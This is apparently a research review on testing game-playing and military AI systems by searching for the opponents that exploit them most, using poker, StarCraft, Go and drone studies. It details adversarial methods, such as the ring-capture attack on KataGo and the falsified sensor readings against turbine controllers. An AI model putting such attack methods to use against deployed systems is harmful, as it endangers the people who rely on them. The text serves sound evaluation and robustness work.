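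The exploiter can query the program's strategy but can't see the program's cards. At the start of each round, it treats all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the exploiter uses the program's strategy to update those probabilities. If a strong hand and a weak hand were equally likely, and the program raises 80% of the time with the strong one and 20% with the weak one, a raise makes the strong hand 80% likely.

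The exploiter then estimates the value of each action, assuming that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter has a 60% chance of winning. Checking, which means passing without a bet, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 chips. The exploiter calculates that if it bets 10, the program will fold 40% of the time, and that its own chance of winning against the remaining hands is 50%. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips, so the exploiter bets.

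Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands for each estimate, in batches of 1,000. A batch usually took less than half an hour on part of a computing cluster when the exploiter could only fold or call, and up to eight hours when it considered 56 bet sizes. The method needs little computation because poker has a simple rule for estimating a position's value. Anyone applying it to air combat would have to invent such a rule, and the exploiter would be weak if the rule's estimates were poor.

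### Training an exploiter

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with learning. Once testers freeze the system under test, its behaviour becomes part of the environment, like the terrain or the weather. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train an agent against it. The best response is the highest-scoring policy the agent could learn.

Their algorithm combines learning with search. At each decision, it guesses the hidden information using probabilities computed from the frozen policy, then simulates many continuations of the game. A neural network estimates the value of the positions where those simulations stop. Training the network on the results of finished games improves later searches.

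This works in many games without expert knowledge, but it needs much more computing power. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's fourth-generation AI chips to play games and four older chips to train the network. The method also must calculate the probability of every possible hidden situation, which is feasible for two cards but not for the positions of fifty unseen drones. A tester could train an exploiter without those probabilities, but it would probably be weaker.

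| Method | What testers need | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | A game they can list in full, and the system's complete policy | 76 processor-days per program in limit poker | Exact exploitability |
| Local best response | The system's action probabilities, and a rule for valuing positions | Up to 8 hours per 1,000 hands in no-limit poker | Lower bound |
| Learned best response | A frozen copy of the system, and a simulator to train in | About 130 AI chips per experiment | Lower bound |

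The last two methods give only a lower bound on the system's weakness because each exploiter is a legal strategy. No legal strategy can score higher on average against the system than the best response, which is the opponent that does the most damage. The estimate can therefore be too high only because of sampling error.

The underestimate can be large. Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on a program that distinguished every hand but knew only a few bet sizes. When the exploiter had to use the same few sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response would have won 90. (The big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets.)

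Making an exploiter wait to bet also greatly increased its winnings. Against a strong program called Slumbot, an exploiter with 56 bet sizes won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the researchers allowed it only to check or call until the third of the four betting rounds, it won 3,763 thousandths. It had been betting too early, before it had much information about Slumbot's cards.

Timbers and colleagues later trained an exploiter against a reconstruction of Slumbot. It won 1,259, more than the impatient version but only a third as much as the patient one. The more general method missed most of a weakness that could be found with a little poker knowledge.

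### What the searches found in poker

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind, which is half as large, the other half. That is an average loss of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and no opponent can make the player lose more. According to Johanson and colleagues, professionals use the rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

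The table gives results for programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The limit figures are exact, and the no-limit figures are the highest that Lisý and Bowling obtained for each program.

| Program | Game | Exploitability (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2010, least exploitable version | Limit | 135 |
| Rockhopper 2010 | Limit | 300 |
| Littlerock 2010 | Limit | 422 |
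| Player who always folds | Both | 750 |
| Act1 2016 | No-limit | at least about 3,300 |
| Slumbot 2016 | No-limit | at least about 4,000 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | No-limit | at least about 4,800 |

All seven limit poker programs that Johanson and colleagues measured were less exploitable than a player who always folds. The no-limit programs Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, but each would have lost more than four times as much to a worst-case opponent as a player who always folds.

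The competition results showed no sign of this. The top three programs finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind of one another in their matches, while their opponents failed to find flaws that could have led to losses of 3,000 thousandths or more. Lisý and Bowling couldn't test the winner in time but expected it to be highly exploitable too. The programs had similar designs, which may partly explain why they didn't expose one another's flaws.

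Most of the weakness came from a simplification the programs shared. To make the game manageable, their developers had grouped similar hands and made each program play every hand in a group the same way. The exploiter based its play on its exact cards, so it could profit whenever the grouping hid an important difference. It won between about 400 and 1,000 per hand even when it could only fold or call. Military software that sorts situations into a few categories could have a similar weakness.

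These poker programs are good evidence for searching, even though they are old and play only one game. Many skilled teams had tried to beat them in competition, yet the searches found losses over a hundred times larger than the margins between the programs. Searching has also worked elsewhere, including in Go, where trained exploiters beat very strong programs.

### When the opponents are weak

The exploitability of the opponents in a test also matters, because a system can score well by taking advantage of their mistakes. If every opponent in the depot game strikes the south, a defence system that always guards the south loses no trucks, which is better than perfect play would achieve. The same system would lose all six to an enemy who struck the north.

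A competent enemy would not have allowed the first result. In the depot game, an attacker who plays perfectly destroys 2 trucks on average, whatever the defender does. A system that loses fewer than 2 on average over many engagements must be facing attackers who make mistakes. Testers who know this average, called the value of the game, can use it to spot scores that are too low to have come from perfect attackers.

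Johanson and colleagues describe PULPO, a program in the 2010 poker competition that traded higher exploitability for better results against weak opponents. It won the event that ranked entrants by total winnings, even though its exploitability of 399 was the second highest of the seven programs they measured. The strategy made sense for that event, but a tester who judged PULPO by its winnings would have overestimated how safe it was.

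Opponents saved during training can have this problem too. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. In one training run, the fourth saved version beat all the earlier ones, but all the later versions beat it by more than they beat those earlier ones. The fourth version had apparently learned something that worked against its predecessors but made it easier to exploit.

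In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used language models to write game-playing programs. They were concerned that fixed opponents would produce programs that relied on those opponents' particular flaws, so once the programs could reliably beat the current opponent, the researchers froze the best one and made it the new opponent.

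A tester can check each opponent by training an exploiter against it. If a brief search finds an easy way to beat an opponent, the system's win over it is weak evidence, because the system may have found the same trick. But testers shouldn't remove every exploitable opponent, since an easily beaten one may still expose a flaw, as always-paper did in rock-paper-scissors.

Testers therefore need both opponents that are hard to exploit, so that easy wins don't inflate the average score, and specialised exploiters that look for the system's flaws.

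### Exploitability and ordinary strength

Many researchers doubt that exploitability measures how good a player is. For example, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

Poker provides evidence for this complaint. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) cites an experiment with a pool of strategies for Leduc poker. The correlation between a strategy's exploitability and its rank in the pool was only 0.15 when the ranking used average winnings, and 0.30 when the ranking came from repeatedly eliminating the worst performer.

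Competition results also show that the program that wins is not always the least exploitable. Rockhopper won the 2010 limit event, narrowly beating three programs that were less exploitable than it was. In 2016, Act1 was the least exploitable of the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, but it lost to Slumbot in direct play.

Rudolph and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that in complex games even a policy with low but nonzero exploitability tends to win reliably in practice. This is compatible with the poker results, because a policy with near-zero exploitability can't lose much to anybody, while two policies with large flaws may perform differently mainly because their usual opponents find the flaws in one and not the other. Exploitability is therefore a better guide to performance among nearly perfect policies than among the flawed ones that military testers are likely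 to see.

Timbers and colleagues treat match results and exploitability as complementary, which seems right for testing. A buyer choosing between two drone-defence systems would want to know both how each performs against ordinary raids and how badly each can fail.

### How hard the exploit is to find

Davis and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that exploitability measures how bad the worst case is, but not how easily an opponent could find it.

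Suppose one defence system fails whenever an attack comes from the north, and another fails just as badly, but only against a single sequence of twenty manoeuvres, each chosen from four. Both systems have the same exploitability. However, an enemy would probably discover the first flaw within a few raids and might never discover the second, because there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences.

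Testers also have advantages that an enemy lacks. Exact and local best responses use the system's action probabilities, and a learned exploiter can practise against a frozen copy as often as its trainers like. Johanson and colleagues think an adversary who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win as much as a best response would. Davis and colleagues add that if a strategy stays private, its owner may not need to worry much about an opponent who exploits it perfectly.

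Secrecy is probably less reliable in war than in a poker competition. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its software and train against it for months. Even without a copy, the enemy can watch how the system responds to real attacks. The enemy also needs to find an exploit only once, because the same attack should then work against every unit running the same policy.

#### Measuring the effort

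Researchers can answer much of this objection by also measuring the difficulty. Davis and colleagues propose testing a policy against a series of increasingly strong exploiters, from an opponent that ignores the policy it faces to a true best response.

They built such a series with a search algorithm called UCT, which learns to exploit a policy by playing sample games against it. With no samples, it acts at random, and its play approaches a best response as the number of samples grows. The number of samples therefore roughly measures how much practice an exploiter needs.

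The invented results below give the share of attackers that two defence systems stop. Both have the same worst case.

| Practice engagements for the exploiter | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 85% |
| 10 million | 40% | 40% |

A tester who reported only the last row would miss that System A is vulnerable to any enemy with a little experience of it, while System B is vulnerable mainly to an enemy with a good simulator and a copy of its software.

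Timbers and colleagues found a difference of this kind in Leduc poker. They trained one exploiter against a player who always folds and another against a CFR+ policy stopped after seven iterations. The two opponents had almost equal exploitability, at 1 and 1.01, but the training curves showed that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit.

Anthony and colleagues measured something similar in Diplomacy, because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. They gave one exploiter general knowledge of the game but only a few samples of its opponents' behaviour. Agents from later in training were harder to exploit this quickly, but the strongest exploiter the team could build did about as well against them as against earlier agents, so their worst known case had hardly changed.

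Davis and colleagues also showed why developers shouldn't rely only on a strategy being hard to exploit. They trained poker strategies to do well against exploiters with a set number of samples. These strategies did better than a near-perfect strategy against exploiters with that number or fewer, but exploiters with many more samples beat them, and a best response beat them badly. A defence designed for an enemy with limited practice could likewise fail against one that practises more than the designers expected.

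The amount of practice needed to find an exploit also depends on who is searching. The patient poker exploiter found much more than the impatient one because somebody had thought of making it wait, which took almost no computing. A human commander might think of a decoy attack in an afternoon that a learning algorithm would need millions of engagements to discover, so the fact that an exploit took a lot of training to find doesn't prove that an enemy couldn't find it.

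### More than two sides

Exploitability is clearest when there are two sides and one side's gain is the other's loss. In that case, a policy with zero exploitability is guaranteed an average score of at least the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, because a player's result can also depend on whether the others help or attack one another.

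Researchers have adapted the measure in different ways. Anthony and colleagues put one exploiter into a game of Diplomacy with six copies of the same agent. Seven identical players would each win about 14% of the time, but the strongest exploiters won 48%. Li, Schultz and colleagues calculate how much each player could gain if only that player changed policy, then average the gains. They used this method for only three small card and dice games, and ranked their programs across more than 400 games by other methods.

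Both versions allow only one player to change at a time, so they can miss an attack that needs cooperation. Suppose two enemy groups are waiting outside the depot. The defenders will destroy either group if it attacks alone, but the groups will win if they attack together. Neither group gains by changing its plan alone, so both groups' gains in the NashConv formula are zero, even though the depot is highly vulnerable to a joint attack.

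Testers can remove this blind spot by treating all the enemies as a single player who controls both groups. The fight then has two sides again, and a search for the best response will include the joint attack. The result may be too pessimistic, because the two groups coordinate perfectly and share information, which they might not be able to do in a real battle, especially if the defender can jam their radios. This approach also doesn't work for forces with different aims, such as a third army that would fight either side, because the defender's opponents are not all trying to maximise the same score.

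## Does a varied population protect against a new opponent?

Searching for the most damaging opponent takes a lot of resources, and testers have to repeat the search whenever the system changes. Building a varied population also takes a lot of resources, but testers could reuse it. If diversity reliably lowered exploitability, they could measure diversity and skip most of the searching.

Training a system against many kinds of opponent may make it harder to exploit, and testing a frozen system against many kinds may reveal more of its weaknesses. Most experiments address only training, and a good result there doesn't show that variety improves testing.

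A varied population of opponents can reveal a flaw in testing even if it did not prevent that flaw in training. Suppose a system learns rock-paper-scissors by practising equally often against three opponents, which always play rock, always play paper and always play scissors. Every policy breaks even on average against them, so the system has no reason to prefer one and may end up always playing rock. Testing it against each opponent separately would immediately reveal the flaw, because it would lose every round to the one that always plays paper.

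Training fails here because the system learns from its average score. AlphaStar reduces this problem by training more often against hard opponents, which Vinyals and colleagues describe as approximately improving the worst result instead of the average.

### What exploiters added to AlphaStar

AlphaStar provides some of the best evidence that a mixed population helps in training. Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one StarCraft map, using one of the game's three races, and left out some types of agent.

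| Agents in the league | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The ratings come from matches against a fixed set of test agents and use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. To measure exploitability, Vinyals and colleagues use relative population performance, which compares whole leagues when each plays the best mixture of its members. Removing the league exploiters reduced relative population performance from 62% to 35%, and removing the main exploiters as well reduced it to 6%.

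This is a large effect, but it isn't clear that variety caused it. Adding a main exploiter makes the league more varied but also adds a search for damaging opponents, which could explain the result equally well. A league with exploiters also has more agents learning at once, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The opponents in the comparison came from the leagues themselves, so the 62% doesn't measure how the largest league would do against an exploiter trained afterwards to beat it.

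A second set of experiments kept only main agents and changed how they chose their opponents.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half the hardest earlier versions | 1,540 | 71% |

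The last column gives the agent's worst result against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. Self-play produced a strong player that could no longer beat some of its old opponents. Practising against all of them equally mostly fixed this, but made the agent 376 points weaker, so it would lose about nine games in ten to the self-play agent. The mixture avoided both problems. None of these agents faced a new exploiter either.

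The source of the variety mattered a great deal, because the agents discovered very little without human examples. When Vinyals and colleagues removed all use of human games from training, the main agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" bot.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the full-sized league against validation agents, which they trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of the league. Over the 44 days of training, the main agents beat a growing share of these validation agents. This is evidence that the league prepared its agents for opponents they had not met. But the validation agents were trained to carry out a chosen strategy well, not to find AlphaStar's weaknesses.

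The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as another sign of growing robustness. The decline could also mean that the exploiters were not good enough. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, which improves on AlphaStar's method, gives each exploiter a goal to pursue and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

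AlphaStar's games against people don't settle whether a varied population protects against a new opponent. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it over a series of games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games measured its strength but did not directly measure how well it would resist an opponent who played it repeatedly. An enemy who faces the same drone software every week could study it over many encounters.

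### Larger populations in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the claim more directly. They trained policies against opponent populations of different sizes, froze the policies and then trained new attackers against each one. An attacker could practise against the frozen policy but couldn't inspect its network.

In the first game, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Each protected policy trained for 25 million time steps, against itself or against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to beat a self-play policy and almost twice as many to beat one trained against 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but the number of steps needed generally rose with the size of the population, at a diminishing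 rate.

Protecting a policy this way meant training every opponent for as long as the policy itself, so a population of 80 required 81 times as much training as self-play. This added 2 billion steps to the defender's training and at most about 15 million to the attacker's.

The protection was also temporary. Attackers trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained policies on average. Against the self-play policies, the attackers' average score got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play policies is less stable, since some were easy to beat and others very hard. So larger populations delayed the first successful attack in Laser Tag but did not give better protection against an attacker that kept training.

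In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful attack in the original game. They added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless messages. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but when there were 50 possible messages, attackers learned to exploit self-play policies.

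In Simple Push, when a policy had trained against two opponents, attackers needed at least as much training as the policy itself to beat it. Populations of 4, 8 or 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a system needs depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and that Simple Push has only a handful. If combat is similar, testers might also need only a few opponents, but nobody knows how many broad strategies a drone raid has.

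The opponents in each population had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. Czempin and Gleave varied the number of opponents but did not measure how differently those opponents played. They ask whether fewer opponents would suffice if training made them as different as possible. They also write that population training may stop many attackers with few resources but is unlikely to stop a sophisticated one such as a nation-state, the kind of attacker that military testers worry about.

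### Go programs that lost to weak players

The best-known evidence against relying on self-play comes from Go. KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program, trained by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not access its weights, and could make only legal moves.

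The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, after using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary otherwise played very badly and lost to human amateurs.

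A weak specialist can complete a cycle even if, as hypothesized, cycles become rare among very strong players. In Go, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary that beats KataGo. Testers who drew their opponents only from the strongest Go programs would have left this adversary out.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary, even with little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games with a variation on the same attack.

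Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later tested whether better defences would hold. They attacked newer versions of KataGo and built two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design made it vulnerable.

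In the table, "visits" are the positions a program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman level at 64 visits.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
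| KataGo after nine rounds of defence, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to its training. Another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The transformer program lost 78% of its games at the same setting to an attacker adapted to it, so the weakness was not limited to the original design.

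The nine-round experiment is the most useful of these for testers. The final program beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of its games to them. A tester using those eight attackers would have passed the program. A new attacker, trained without access to any intermediate version, won 81% of its games against the program, so the discovery gap was more than 70 percentage points.

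More search did help. When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker's win rate fell to 4% and the attacker stopped improving with training. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes few resources. However, the program had to learn each variation of the attack separately. To a human player, the attacks in successive rounds looked like minor variations on one idea, with rings of different sizes and in different places, and all were about equally easy to counter.

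Supporters of diversity can fairly reply that none of these programs trained against a varied population. In self-play, a program's only opponent shares its blind spots, and each of the nine rounds of attack produced a version of the same trick. Tseng and colleagues partly agree, naming diversity in training as one of two gaps in current methods. They think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest trying PSRO. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

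Searching for more attacks also did not produce more variety. One exception was an attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo that did not use a ring, but tricked the program into giving away two stones for no benefit. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early, less specialised version of the adversary to encourage exploration. The same starting point later led the new attacker back to using a ring.

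The measured results for policies trained with real population methods are not much more encouraging. The population-trained policies in *Reinforcement Learning* lost most of their games against new exploiters, and PSRO had no advantage over simpler self-play in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Both results concern particular methods and games, so a better way of generating variety might still work.

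### The latest opponent or all the earlier ones

Developers who save old opponents have to decide how much to train against them. Two studies from 2026 compare training against the latest opponent with training against the whole history of opponents.

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small drones in a simulated arena six metres wide. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within a 60-degree field of view and a range of three metres, and the evader tries to escape from view. They used three training regimes. In the first, each drone trained against its opponent's current policy. In the other two, it trained against saved opponent policies, chosen either with equal probability or more often if it was failing against them. The pursuer and evader each received about 3.9 billion steps of experience in every regime. The two regimes with saved opponents needed twice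 as many simulated arenas because only one drone in each arena was learning.

The researchers first played the trained drones against one another, including pairs from different training regimes. Training against the latest opponent gave the best average results for both pursuers and evaders. But pursuers whose training had concentrated on their failures did best against evaders from both of the regimes that used saved opponents.

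The results were different against two simple scripted drones, which served as a common reference. The table gives the share of time the evader was in view.

| Training opponents | Learned pursuer, scripted evader | Scripted pursuer, learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 85% | 12% |
| All saved policies equally | 83% | 6% |
| Saved policies, mostly those it failed against | 87% | 5% |

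The pursuers' results are too close to tell apart, since each figure averages only two training runs. The evaders differ more. Those trained against saved policies were in the scripted pursuer's view about half as long as those trained against the latest policy. The evaders trained against the latest policy got worse during training, as the scripted pursuer kept them in view 4% of the time early on and 12% at the end. They seem to have lost the ability to escape a simple pursuer while learning to escape a sophisticated one.

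In the second study, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to turn two wind turbines so that they produce more power together. An adversary falsified sensor readings such as wind speed and direction, within fixed limits, to make the controller do badly. In one method, which the researchers call an arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In another, it trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. In a third, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

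The researchers chose the best controller and the strongest adversary from each method, and added a controller trained only on ordinary noise. The arms-race controller was the most robust. Its worst result was still a 7.9% gain in power over leaving the turbines facing the wind. The worst reported results for the other controllers were losses of 32% and 39%, the larger one for the controller trained on noise. In normal operation, however, controllers trained against all earlier adversaries performed best in nearly every round.

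This result is weak evidence against the idea that a wider range of training opponents improves the worst case. Quick and colleagues used five wind conditions and warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results. They also picked the arms-race controller after comparing all its generations, some of which no longer worked with honest sensors. They did not train a new adversary against the winning controller for the final comparison. Within the arms race, each adversary usually beat the controller it had trained against, so a new one might well have turned the 7.9% gain into a loss.

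Both studies, like AlphaStar, suggest that training against past opponents mainly helps a system retain what it has learned. An evader that has practised against old pursuers is less likely to lose to one of them, or to something equally simple. This is useful in a military system, because an enemy may well use simple tactics, but it is different from resistance to an opponent who is looking for a new weakness.

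### Opponents from outside the league

The opponents in a league usually descend from a few policies, so even a large league may have little variety. A card-game experiment shows how much this can affect a system's apparent quality. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, in which neither player can see the other's hand. The ten training runs covered five recipes, which differed in the policies an agent first learned to imitate and the opponents it then practised against.

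Recipes A and A-plus differed in a single setting. Both had a pool of 30 fixed opponents, and the software kept adding saved copies of the learning agent to it. In A-plus, the software chose from the fixed opponents alone at least 40% of the time. Late in training, A-plus agents still played almost 60% of their games against fixed opponents. Agents from B-grpo, a recipe whose fixed opponents all came from one learning algorithm, played about 30% of theirs against fixed ones.

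Ananda Kumar then played the 20 highest-rated agents from all the recipes against one another and against four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two large language models that received the same information as the agents. The table gives averages for three of the recipes.

| Recipe | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based program | Language models' score against it | Average rank among the 20 agents |
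|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 93.9% | 97.3% | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.8% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 89.6% | 93.2% | 11.6% | 5.4 |

A-plus was the hardest recipe for all four outside opponents to beat, yet its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the internal playoff. Across the 20 agents, playoff rank was almost unrelated to rank against the language models. A developer who used only the playoff would have discarded the recipe that did best against the outside opponents.

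Two of these outsiders, the random player and the rule-based program, were not really new to A-plus, because they were among the fixed opponents in its training pool. The language models were new to every agent, and A-plus still did clearly better than A against them, cutting their score by half. But the language models were weak players, winning only 10.5% and 13.3% of their games against the trained agents, so these results are little evidence of what a dedicated exploiter could do.

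The experiment also used only one random seed per recipe. Ananda Kumar proposes that an agent trained mostly on copies of itself learns to beat opponents that play like it, while training against fixed opponents teaches it to handle other styles. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require trying several values for the 40% setting, which the experiment did not do.

A more varied pool also did not guarantee better results. Recipe A's fixed opponents came from five learning algorithms and a rule-based program, so its pool was nominally more varied than B-grpo's, but A did worse than B-grpo both in the playoff and against the language models. The two recipes also learned from different teachers, so the pool may not be the cause. Comparing A with A-plus suggests that a varied pool may help little if the agent rarely plays against most of its members.

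### Variety in the test itself

The system is frozen during testing, so varied opponents can't improve it. They can only raise the chance that the test includes an opponent that exposes its flaw. Suppose a game has 1,000 types of opponent, and each system has a fatal weakness to one type, which is equally likely to be any of them. Fifty copies of one opponent have a 0.1% chance of exposing the weakness, and fifty opponents of different types have a 5% chance. Variety makes the test fifty times as likely to find the weakness, but the test still misses it 95% of the time. If there were only 60 types, fifty different opponents would find it 83% of the time.

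Real weaknesses aren't spread so evenly, which helps the tester. Systems trained in similar ways often share them. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without further training. It also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built later. Even these few losses are a warning, because a superhuman program should never lose to a player that amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero.

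A varied archive of old exploiters could therefore be useful for spotting warning signs, even when none of them is the worst opponent for the new system. Testers would have to look for losses to opponents that should be easy to beat, because an overall average would hide them. They would also have to keep the archive away from developers so that the system could not be trained against it. In the nine-round Go experiment, the program had trained against all eight of the attackers it beat, so its success against them was partly a test of memory.

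None of the experiments above varied the diversity of a test while holding the systems fixed. The card-game study comes closest, because it tested the same frozen agents against two sets of opponents and got very different rankings. But the two sets differed in strength, size and origin as well as variety, and the study did not estimate any agent's worst possible result. Morrill and colleagues selected varied test opponents, but they did so to predict results against a larger set of known opponents.

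To settle the question, researchers could start with a small game in which software can calculate exact best responses. They would train perhaps 30 systems by different methods and freeze them. They would then assemble many test populations from a separate collection of opponents. The populations would be equal in size and similar in average strength, but some would have high diversity scores and others low ones. None of the opponents could have trained against the systems, because the test would then include a search for the systems' weaknesses. The systems could not have practised against the opponents either.

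The researchers would play every system against every population, record its worst result and subtract the true worst result to get the discovery gap. If the gap shrinks as diversity rises, with size and strength held equal, variety is useful in testing. They would need to repeat the comparison for several diversity measures, because effective diversity and expected cardinality can rank two populations differently. They should also spend the same amount of computation on training exploiters directly against each system. A diverse population can replace that search only if it finds about as many weaknesses with the same computation, or if testers can reuse it often enough to spread the computation of building it over many tests.

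The exact calculations in the first stage would take about an hour for 30 systems, using the software that Rudolph and colleagues released for small games. A second stage could use a drone simulator, where the researchers would have to replace the exact worst result with the result against the most damaging opponent that several independent searches could find. The gaps would then be minimum estimates, but the comparison between varied and uniform populations would still be informative.

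A good average across systems would not be enough. Suppose the varied populations exposed the worst weakness in 28 of the 30 systems and missed it in the other two. The correlation between diversity and a small gap might look strong, but a tester with one new system could not tell whether it was like the 28 or the two.

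## What does a failed search for an exploit prove?

Suppose testers train an exploiter against the depot's defence system for two weeks, and the exploiter never does more damage than the opponents they already had. The system may have no serious weakness, or it may have one that this exploiter was too weak to find. To judge which is more likely, testers need evidence about the exploiter as well as the system. Some of that evidence can come from games small enough for software to calculate the true worst case.

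### How close learned exploiters come to the exact answer

Timbers and colleagues ran their learned exploiter against fixed policies whose exact weakness they knew or could limit. Some were very simple. Others came from CFR+, the algorithm for near-perfect play, which they stopped after ten iterations so that the policies still had flaws. The games included poker, the bidding game Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, in which detectives hunt a hidden fugitive across a map.

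| Fixed policy | Game | Share of the exact weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Leduc poker, small Goofspiel, small Scotland Yard maps | 95–99% |
| Random moves | Limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Always raises | Limit Texas hold'em | 89% |
| Always raises | No-limit Texas hold'em with four actions | At least 77% |
| CFR+ after ten iterations | Small Goofspiel, small Scotland Yard maps | 95–99.9% |

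The 77% is probably too low, because the researchers had only an upper limit on the exact value for that game.

These are good results, and Scotland Yard at least resembles a military pursuit. But most of the policies were easy to exploit. A player who always raises has a large flaw that shows up in every hand, so a learning algorithm is very likely to find it. The same exploiter missed most of the known weakness in Slumbot, a much stronger player.

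No exploiter was best against every policy. In limit hold'em, local best response found 65% of the random player's exploitability, while the learned exploiter found 90%. Against a player who always calls, local best response found slightly more, 99% compared with 97%. Since each result is a lower bound on exploitability, testers can run several exploiters and keep the highest result.

### A better start and a bigger budget

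Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against two Go programs built like DeepMind's AlphaZero. The exploiters won about 20% of games against one program and 40% against the other. A tester who failed a program only if an exploiter won most of its games against it would have passed both.

The researchers then began the exploiter's training against a much weaker AlphaZero, limited to one simulated continuation per move. They kept what the exploiter had learned and raised the limit in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, the program's normal setting. This raised the exploiter's win rate to around 90%. The algorithm used to search for exploits was the same, so the earlier failures came from the starting point and not from the strength of the Go programs.

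Anthony and colleagues measured how an exploiter's results in Diplomacy changed with its budget. On each turn, the exploiter samples many possible sets of orders for its own units. It also uses the policy it is trying to exploit to sample what the other six players might do. A neural network estimates the value of the position that each combination would produce, and the exploiter chooses the orders with the highest average value.

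The researchers gave the exploiter one, two or four samples of the other players' moves. They also compared two kinds of exploiter, one that relied on outside knowledge of the game and one that could use the target's own networks. The table shows the exploiter's win rate in percentage points above the 14% that seven equal players would each average.

| Target | Exploiter's knowledge | 1 sample | 2 samples | 4 samples |
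|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained against its latest version | Outside | 0.8 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| Agent trained against its latest version | Target's networks | 16.0 | 25.1 | 34.1 |
| Same agent with a one-turn search added | Outside | −2.7 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Same agent with a one-turn search added | Target's networks | 4.9 | 10.9 | 18.7 |

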